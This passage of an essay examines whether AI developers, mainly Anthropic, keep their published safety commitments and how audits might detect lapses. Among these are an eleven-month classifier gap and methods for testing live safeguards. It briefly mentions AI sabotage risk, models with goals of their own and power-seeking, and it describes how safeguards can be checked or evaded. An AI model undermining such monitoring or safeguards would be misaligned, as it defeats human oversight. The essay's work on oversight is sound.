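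Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise to pause, and there is no good evidence that it broke the promise. It wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies continued. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. An auditor cannot check compliance with that statement because it does not require Anthropic to do anything.

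Anthropic also removed a less famous commitment in the same rewrite. It had promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would write a formal argument that it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise of a formal argument.

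Anthropic appears to have removed the commitment just before it fell due. Its conduct fits its stated view that the threshold was badly defined at least as well as it fits an attempt to avoid the work, because it had also published a report on much the same danger, the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. When it launched its previous model, it had promised such reports for more capable models.

Other changes in the rewrite were easier to miss. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories and dropped its references to cyber operations, without explaining why in the new policy. It also weakened the 2025 version's promise to periodically release information about internal reports that it might have broken the policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July, Anthropic says only that it "may"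 give public notice of such a report if the report proves true and involves a material safety risk.

Anthropic did not mention this last change in its post on the rewrite, and its changelog entry for version 3.0 is little more than a link to that post. Readers who relied on these summaries would miss the change, though they could find it by comparing the two documents line by line.

### The disputed deadline for Claude Mythos Preview

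Version 3.0 had been in force for six weeks when an outside reader accused Anthropic of missing one of its deadlines, in a case involving Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to make the model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and was providing it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how a new model affected its latest risk analysis in two cases:

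- when it publicly deployed a model that was significantly more capable than those it had already analysed
- within 30 days of determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models

Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos's risks on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was probably too late under the rule on public deployment. Anthropic said in its announcement that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and it also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The paper finds no principled definition of public deployment that includes those organisations but excludes the earlier partners, which were large companies such as Microsoft and Google.

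Anthropic had not defined the term, so it could reply that neither group was the public and that the deployment became public only with the announcement. This is a reasonable reading of ordinary English, but it would allow a company to give a powerful model to dozens of other companies for months without having to give anyone an analysis, which can hardly be the rule's purpose.

The rule on internal use is even more open to interpretation. Anthropic first deployed the model internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published the discussion. But the 30 days start when Anthropic *determines* that the model poses significant additional risks, and it had set no deadline for that decision. If it decided after 8 March, or never decided, it did not miss the 30-day deadline. It had judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be a significant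 increase. The reader thought the case could go either way.

The date caused further confusion because Anthropic had also published version 3.0 and its first Risk Report on 24 February. Risk Reports are Anthropic's regular public assessments of its models' dangers, and must cover internal models that pose significant additional risks. Participants in *joanv's shortform*, an online discussion, could not tell whether the model went into use before or after the report was published.

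The reader considered most of this nitpicking, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can write and follow a checklist. Even so, the dispute shows how a gap can fail to meet the fourth condition for detection. All but one of the important dates were public, yet a motivated reader who had the rule still could not say whether Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic revised its approach to these updates in May, but in the July version the 30 days still start when Anthropic makes its own determination, and the rule still does not define what counts as deploying a model publicly.

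### A safeguard with an eleven-month gap

The AI case that most resembles the unconnected pumps at Chalk River became public in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used its second Risk Report, which covered February to July, to disclose a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, though the new rating was no higher than "low".

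The classifiers are a central part of the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. If the gap was in those classifiers, it cannot have closed before April 2026, so it was still open in February, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and cited the classifiers as a success of its policy. The people who assessed the safeguards for that report would have missed it.

This commitment continues after the company first meets it, like the promise to keep fuel oil ready for a reactor's emergency generators. An auditor who confirmed in May 2025 that Anthropic had activated its safeguards could have been right without learning whether they would stay in place over the following year.

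Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which is strong evidence against lasting concealment. Its new framework may be part of the reason. Since February 2026, it has required each Risk Report to describe any noteworthy case in which Anthropic's safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report said. The 2025 version had no such rule for regular public reports, so this addition counts against critics' view that the rewrite was only a retreat.

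### Evidence from other developers

The evidence about other companies is harder to classify. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Google DeepMind had taken weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model, and that the first version, published in April, contained little detail. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days.

Neither report by itself shows that a developer left a commitment unfulfilled. A late safety report breaks a commitment only if the developer had promised it by a certain date or event, such as the model's release. A developer that tests a model in days may have skipped promised tests, or may have run all of them faster with more staff and better software. An auditor would have to compare the developer's list of promised tests with the results for that model to tell which.

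Some commitments could also become legal requirements, because California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers all call for published frameworks on catastrophic risk. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and still describes the RSP as voluntary. An auditor who received only one of these two documents would have an incomplete list of Anthropic's safety commitments.

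### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders often know what a company promised and what it released, but not what happened inside the company between the two. In the disputes over ASL-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, they did not know when a model triggered a test or when someone at Anthropic reached a decision. A company could publish such dates, at least after the model's release, without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

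Audits also depend on the company to disclose which models exist. Anthropic's August 2026 report included results for an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi could only guess why Anthropic had not released it, suggesting that it might be specialised for internal work, or too capable or dangerous to release. Without the report, outsiders would have had no reason to ask whether Anthropic had applied its safeguards to this model.

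Companies may also withhold parts of their reports from the public. Anthropic removes some material from the public versions of its Risk Reports to protect trade secrets, privacy and public safety, among other reasons. Since a revision in July 2026, it has had to disclose each omission and try to give a brief reason. The same revision reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. Anthropic recorded this change openly, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice that a report is wrong.

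Finally, the company usually judges its own progress. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) explains how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That phrase covers both finished and unfinished work, so a reader has to check whether each commitment has been met.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0, has a similar weakness. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic could meet this goal by starting the projects, whatever their results, so the NRC's distinction between performing an action and only initiating one applies here too. But Anthropic then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way, which should be easier to check.

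### The case for letting frameworks change

Developers have a good argument for revising their frameworks, because they wrote them for systems that did not exist yet. In 2023, Anthropic's models were essentially chatbots. By 2026 they could browse the web, write and run software, and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic also learned that some of its promises required measurements nobody could make. For example, it could not predict a model's abilities well enough to guarantee a sixfold buffer. A company that kept such a promise on paper would only be producing numbers to satisfy an auditor.

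Supporters add that a commitment can be useful without being permanent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a writer who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 says one aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company has said that a certain model is unsafe to train without certain safeguards, its staff will work hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. Anthropic says this worked for ASL-3, where the need to comply led it to develop better classifiers.

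People are embarrassed by a missed target only if they expect it to stay in place. Staff who have seen the company withdraw several commitments may reasonably expect it to withdraw the next one. When Obsolete raised this concern, Anthropic's spokesperson objected that the company could not change its policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This prevents casual changes, but everyone involved except the trust belongs to the company that made the promise.

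Anthropic seems to recognise the danger. In the 2026 policy, it says it will strive not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It must also report missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its Risk Reports.

The argument from new knowledge supports some of Anthropic's changes much better than others. It is convincing for the buffer and the testing schedule, where experience showed that the original rules produced worse tests. It is weaker for the promise to pause, because Anthropic dropped that promise mainly in response to competitors' behaviour. The company already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and had provided for an emergency caused by a reckless one. It later learned that governments were slower to act than it had hoped, and that its own tests were less conclusive. These discoveries bear on how much Anthropic would lose by pausing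 and how persuasive a pause would be, but they do not show that the models had become safer to build without one.

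## Whether audits of AI safety frameworks would find them

A developer may have good reasons to change a commitment later, but someone has to check whether it keeps the commitment until then. For now, developers mostly check themselves. Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028, and researchers have proposed several more demanding checks. How much auditors would find depends mainly on whether they can test the safeguards themselves or only read about them.

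### How developers check themselves

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the policy. This is closer to a line manager's job than to an internal auditor's.

Employees can report suspected breaches through a separate channel. In February 2026, Anthropic added more ways to report and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. Informal questions are useful because an engineer who sees a disabled safeguard may not know whether the policy covers it. But employees can report only problems they notice, and the gap in Anthropic's classifiers went unnoticed for months.

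On 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic must now also brief the Trust regularly. These changes make the reviewers' appointment somewhat independent of Anthropic. But a reviewer mainly judges whether the report's analysis is sound, and could agree with every step without learning that a safeguard had stopped working.

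A compliance review would address that question more directly. After its own review in 2024, Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance with its policy. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside compliance reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Those promises are themselves safety commitments, so an auditor could start by asking each company for the resulting report.

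OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and its board can overrule senior managers on some safety decisions. It has also committed to outside audits of its security controls. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. These bodies may question decisions closely when advising on them, but that is different from checking afterwards whether staff carried them out.

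*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers commissioned outside tests of particular model capabilities and obtained security certificates, but it found little evidence that anyone was checking compliance with safety frameworks.

### Who would do the auditing

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed a permanent audit team inside each company that is independent of senior managers and reports to the board. He argued that pausing a model because its safeguards are inadequate would be extremely expensive, so the people who would have to do it have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors could attend their meetings, interview them and read their documents to find out whether they were complying only superficially.

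The same team could also take reports from whistleblowers. In one of Schuett's examples, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An internal auditor could take the concern to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. This would help satisfy the fifth condition for detection, which Chalk River's Safety Review Committee did not meet.

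Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. He therefore wants outside auditors as well, and suggests that companies train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues describe having a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The company could then restrict its most sensitive information to its own staff.

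Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could carry out outside reviews. The two most promising are the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. The accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information, but know little about advanced AI. The testing organisations know the technology but have not done compliance reviews. An accounting firm could therefore lead the review and hire a testing organisation as a subcontractor. The accountants would know to ask for a missing test record, and the testers could tell whether the record described a meaningful test.

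*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the strictest proposals on independence. It proposes that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that people who move between AI companies and audit firms observe waiting periods. It also calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them financially dependent on the company. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports this last proposal, although it tested several changes at once.

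The small number of leading AI developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. A common rule in other industries is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. A firm with six equal clients gets about 17 per cent from each, so a specialist auditor of leading AI developers could easily break the rule. It would need a higher limit or a lot of work from other clients.

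### What the auditor would examine

An auditor first has to turn the framework into questions with definite answers. Homewood and colleagues suggest doing this with a control framework. The company names an objective, such as keeping its safety case accurate after it releases a model, and lists the controls that support that objective. In their example, the controls include two employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. The auditor tests a random selection of the controls and records whether each is in place.

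This gives the auditor a usable list, but a company could pass every check in the example with a safety case that was months out of date, because the controls are meant to keep the document accurate and none tests whether it is. Critics of management-system audits would expect this problem. A company could largely avoid it by adding a control in which someone picks five statements from the safety case and compares them with the live system.

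The evidence matters just as much. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural information, such as process documents and internal reports, describes how it puts those intentions into effect.
- Operational information comes from staff interviews, working messages and watching people do their jobs.
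- Technical information comes from the models and computer systems, for example from logs and the reviewer's own tests.

Their "minimalist" review uses only the first kind of information. Whenever the company chooses, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and judges the framework as written. The company then announces only that a review took place. Their "comprehensive" review uses all four kinds, adds outside experts and a detailed control framework, and takes place every year.

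Homewood and colleagues think a minimalist review is feasible for a leading company's first attempt, but they admit that a reviewer with only structural information may not find gaps in compliance. If a company announced that it had undergone such a review, readers would learn almost nothing about whether it kept its commitments. They might still feel reassured, which would be worse than no review.

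Brundage and colleagues address this risk by attaching one of four levels of assurance to each audit, so that readers know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months; tests of one system and limited internal information | Basic failures of safeguards and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
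| 2 | Several months; internal documents, interviews and samples of logs | Careless work and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample and long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks, several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

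For honest non-completion, the most important step is from level 1 to level 2. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, which doesn't help if staff are sincerely mistaken, while a level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. Levels 3 and 4 offer much more protection against deception, which matters less here, but the continuous monitoring would also catch honest lapses between visits.

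Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and that level 3 might be possible in early 2027. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. Some of the authors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may have a stake in the idea as well as relevant experience.

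### What would happen to the findings

A company that learns of a broken commitment still has to decide what to do. Homewood and colleagues consider three responses: carry on as before, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. They suggest the second for a comprehensive review. Before the review, the company would decide which areas are key and which actions, such as releasing a new model, it would delay.

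This is a good way to make a finding matter, but Homewood and colleagues would let the company act only on the findings it agreed with. AECL disagreed with its regulator about whether the Chalk River upgrades were complete, and carried on. A company could reasonably insist on correcting factual errors, but the board or an outside body should settle any dispute about whether it broke a commitment.

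Companies could publish a summary and give more detail to governments and business customers under confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Publishing less protects secrets and may make staff more candid, but if a finding never leaves the company, only its managers can make sure the problem is fixed.

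### What the law requires

Illinois passed the first American law requiring independent audits of AI developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

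The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The words "comply with" turn the promises in that framework into requirements, which also gives developers a reason to promise less in it. A developer could put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document, like Anthropic's RSP, and the auditor might then never examine them.

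The audits begin on the same date. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the main conditions. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts of interest. They must assess the developer's internal controls and judge whether it has substantially complied with the Act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law also gives auditors access to all the materials they need.

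Although the developer still hires the auditor, these rules give auditors better access and a clearer route to a regulator than most earlier checks did. They help less with the fourth condition, that the auditor classes the gap as a breach. An auditor could find a safeguard missing for one group of users and still conclude that the developer had substantially complied. The focus on internal controls could also lead auditors to examine procedures instead of safeguards.

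The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Bad publicity or the loss of a large customer would probably worry such a company more.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are weaker on audits than the Illinois law, although Illinois closely followed their definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither requires an independent audit. Both require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so a developer that uses none can comply by saying so. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI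 Models* (2026).

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice must make someone responsible for assessing how it manages the most serious risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The code lets the company use its own staff for this, as Gomez and colleagues explain. Schuett's internal audit team would be one way to do it.

More laws may follow. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

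Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could notice a change on the day it happened if the company gave them access to the relevant systems.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the president would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The pledges and the accord are also safety commitments, but they are only weeks old, so it is too early to judge whether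 the companies will keep them.

### How to check software directly

At Chalk River, physical verification would have meant following a cable to see whether it reached the pumps. An auditor can't trace software physically, but can still check it directly.

If a classifier should block questions about chemical weapons, for example, the auditor can send one through the same route that a customer would use. If the question is refused, the auditor also needs to see in the system's log that the classifier examined and blocked it, because the model may have refused by itself while the classifier was switched off.

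The test has to use the live system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine a test version whose settings differ from those customers use. A company can change how the system behaves without changing the model, by adjusting a filter, giving the model a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model. At level 2, auditors would therefore compare statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company has released.

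Access controls need a different test. In October 2024, Anthropic described how it planned to protect its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Employees would get only temporary access, and only after giving a reason, using a hardware security device and obtaining approval. Since reading the access policy would show only what was supposed to happen, an auditor could ask an employee without approval to try to open the files, which should fail. The auditor could also check that each entry in a month of access logs has a matching approval.

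Anthropic called these plans non-binding, so a failed test would not by itself show that the company had broken a commitment. The auditor would first have to establish what the policy in force required.

Test records are harder to check, because an auditor who arrives in December cannot watch a safety test that took place in March. The original logs can show when the test ran, on which version of the model and with which techniques. The auditor can also repeat a sample of the tests, which is part of a level 2 audit. Similar results are good evidence that the company described its tests accurately, but the auditor still needs the dated logs to confirm that the company ran them before the model's release.

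Direct checks prove less about software than about pumps. A connected pump will probably still be connected next week, but an engineer can switch off a classifier minutes after the auditor leaves, or switch it off for only one customer. The result therefore holds only for the routes tested, at the time of the test. But an auditor can send the same question through forty routes in an afternoon, which is much quicker than inspecting forty pumps.

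### One Anthropic commitment under five conditions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required it to meet its ASL-3 deployment standard once a model reached certain capability thresholds. It planned to do so partly with classifiers, and to adjust the safeguards for carefully vetted partners who needed it, such as for safety testing.

Suppose an engineer switches off the classifiers for one partner's safety tests. The tests end after a month, but nobody switches the classifiers back on, and the partner's staff use the model without them for other work for the next eleven months. This invented example shows the kind of problem an auditor would face. It is not an account of how the gap Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 arose.

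1. The commitment is on the list. An auditor who copies commitments from the policy will write down "meet the deployment standard". The classifiers and the exemptions appeared in plans that Anthropic called non-binding, so the auditor may list neither. The auditor needs a more specific item, such as "every exemption has an end date, and the classifiers are back on by then".
2. The commitment is sampled. If Anthropic has 40 partners with special access and the auditor picks ten at random, there is a one in four chance of picking the right one. An automatic test of all 40 would remove this problem.
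3. The test reaches the work itself. The auditor may read the approval for the exemption, find it properly signed and move on. A question sent through the partner's account, together with the classifier's log, would reveal the gap.
4. The gap is classed as a breach. Anthropic could reply that its plans allowed exemptions. The auditor can answer this only if the approval says what the exemption was for or when it should have ended.
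5. The finding reaches someone who can act. The engineer could correct the fault in minutes, but only the board or senior managers could order a search for other forgotten exemptions.

The existing and proposed checks would probably perform very differently. Nobody has tried them on a known gap, so the table gives judgements based on what each check involves.

| Check | Would it find the gap? | Main difficulty |
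|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reporting channel | Only if an employee notices | Staff may assume that the exemption is still valid |
| External review of a Risk Report | Probably not | The reviewer works mainly from Anthropic's description of its safeguards |
| Schuett's internal audit team | Quite possibly | The team needs technical staff and a reason to look at exemptions |
| Minimalist compliance review | Almost certainly not | The reviewer sees only high-level documents |
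| Comprehensive compliance review | Quite possibly | Someone must have listed exemptions as a control |
| Level 1 audit | Probably not | The auditor tests one system, usually with standard settings |
| Level 2 audit | If the partner is in the sample | The auditor cannot examine everything |
| Level 3 audit | Probably, and soon | The monitoring must cover partners' accounts |
| Illinois audit | Uncertain | The auditor may consider one partner too minor to affect substantial compliance |

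Spending more on an audit doesn't necessarily make it better at finding unfulfilled commitments. A level 2 team could spend months and over a million dollars on a company's main product without opening the list of exemptions, while a junior internal auditor could find the gap in a morning by asking which safeguards were switched off, for whom and until when.

### Why a yearly audit soon goes out of date

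Leading developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. An auditor who visits once a year would therefore have about three new models to examine, and the company might already have withdrawn some of them.

The promises also change quickly. Anthropic had five versions of its policy in force at different times between January and June 2026. An auditor covering that period would first have to work out which version applied on each date, because a test that was late under one version might be on time under the next.

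An auditor is also more likely to find a long gap than a short one. Suppose an auditor tests the live safeguards on one day each year, and a gap is equally likely to begin on any day. A gap that lasts eleven months has about a 92 per cent chance of being open on the day of the test, while a gap that lasts one month has about an 8 per cent chance. Testing every three months would raise the chance for a one-month gap to about 33 per cent, and an automatic weekly test would catch every gap of that length.

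Auditors can use logs to find a gap that has already closed, but only if the company keeps the logs long enough. If it deletes them after 90 days, an auditor who comes once a year can check only the 90 days before each audit.

Gomez and colleagues argue that audit findings go out of date at different speeds. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and those about committees and decision rights last longest. Yearly audits are therefore best suited to the areas furthest from the safeguards themselves. This gives a company that wants a certificate valid for a whole year a good reason to ask for an audit of its committees.

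The best approach is to check different things at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues propose examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing decisions when the company releases a model or has a serious incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing settings automatically. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards, and the conclusion would lapse when those changed.

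Reviews on fixed dates have another weakness. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may behave differently when they expect a reviewer. They suggest that a review before a model's release could turn this into an advantage, because staff would take the most care when the risk was greatest. But a company with a launch date would press the reviewer to finish quickly.

### Whether such audits are likely to work

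Supporters point out that companies in other industries already let financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers see sensitive information under strict conditions. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Audits would therefore probably bring some benefit even if auditors missed a good deal, but we cannot infer from this evidence what share of unfulfilled AI commitments they would find.

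Cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies covered by the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is about 0.1 per cent of revenue for level 1 and at least 0.2 per cent for level 2. Taking up the time of the few engineers who understand the systems may be a greater burden than the fee.

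The shortage of expert auditors is more serious. Illinois requires expertise in the safety of advanced models, and many people with that expertise work for AI companies or own shares in them. Excluding all of them may leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do specific technical tasks under an independent lead auditor, which seems a reasonable compromise.

But many commitments take less specialist knowledge to check than this objection implies. Any competent auditor can check whether a company published a report on time or closed an account when it promised to. Gomez and colleagues think ordinary skills in computer security auditing transfer well to access controls, monitoring and incident response. Auditors need scarce experts mainly for questions such as whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was good enough.

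Audits also carry a risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers all kinds of third parties, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors cause leaks. They also describe a case in which an insider at Amazon's cloud business spotted a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Even if auditors rarely cause leaks, one stolen set of model weights could do more harm than many ordinary leaks.

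Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by making auditors work on site, recording which files they open and dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. Many direct checks also require auditors to see little secret information. For example, an auditor can test a classifier using a customer's access and the classifier's log, without seeing the model weights or learning how the company trained the model. Fear of leaks is therefore a better argument for limiting what auditors may take away than for limiting them to policy documents.

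Employees may also hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain financially from a model's release. A few private interviews are unlikely to overcome this. Direct tests also help, because their results do not depend on how candid the staff are.

The most serious objection, and one that worries even supporters, is that the audits will turn into paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "checkbox exercise", and Homewood and colleagues give a similar warning about frameworks with vague commitments. Companies often write that they "may" consult experts or "expect" to improve their security, and an auditor cannot find a company in breach of such a statement. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing these clauses with conditions that trigger a definite action, and asking reviewers to list every commitment they found too vague to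 test. Publishing that list would be useful even if the audit found no breaches.

Illinois can still reduce the risk before the first audits. According to LegiScan's summary, the state's emergency management agency will issue guidance on the Act in consultation with the attorney general. If the Act allows it, the agency could ask auditors to test a sample of safeguards on live systems, examine every exemption, and report each broken commitment separately from their overall verdict on substantial compliance.
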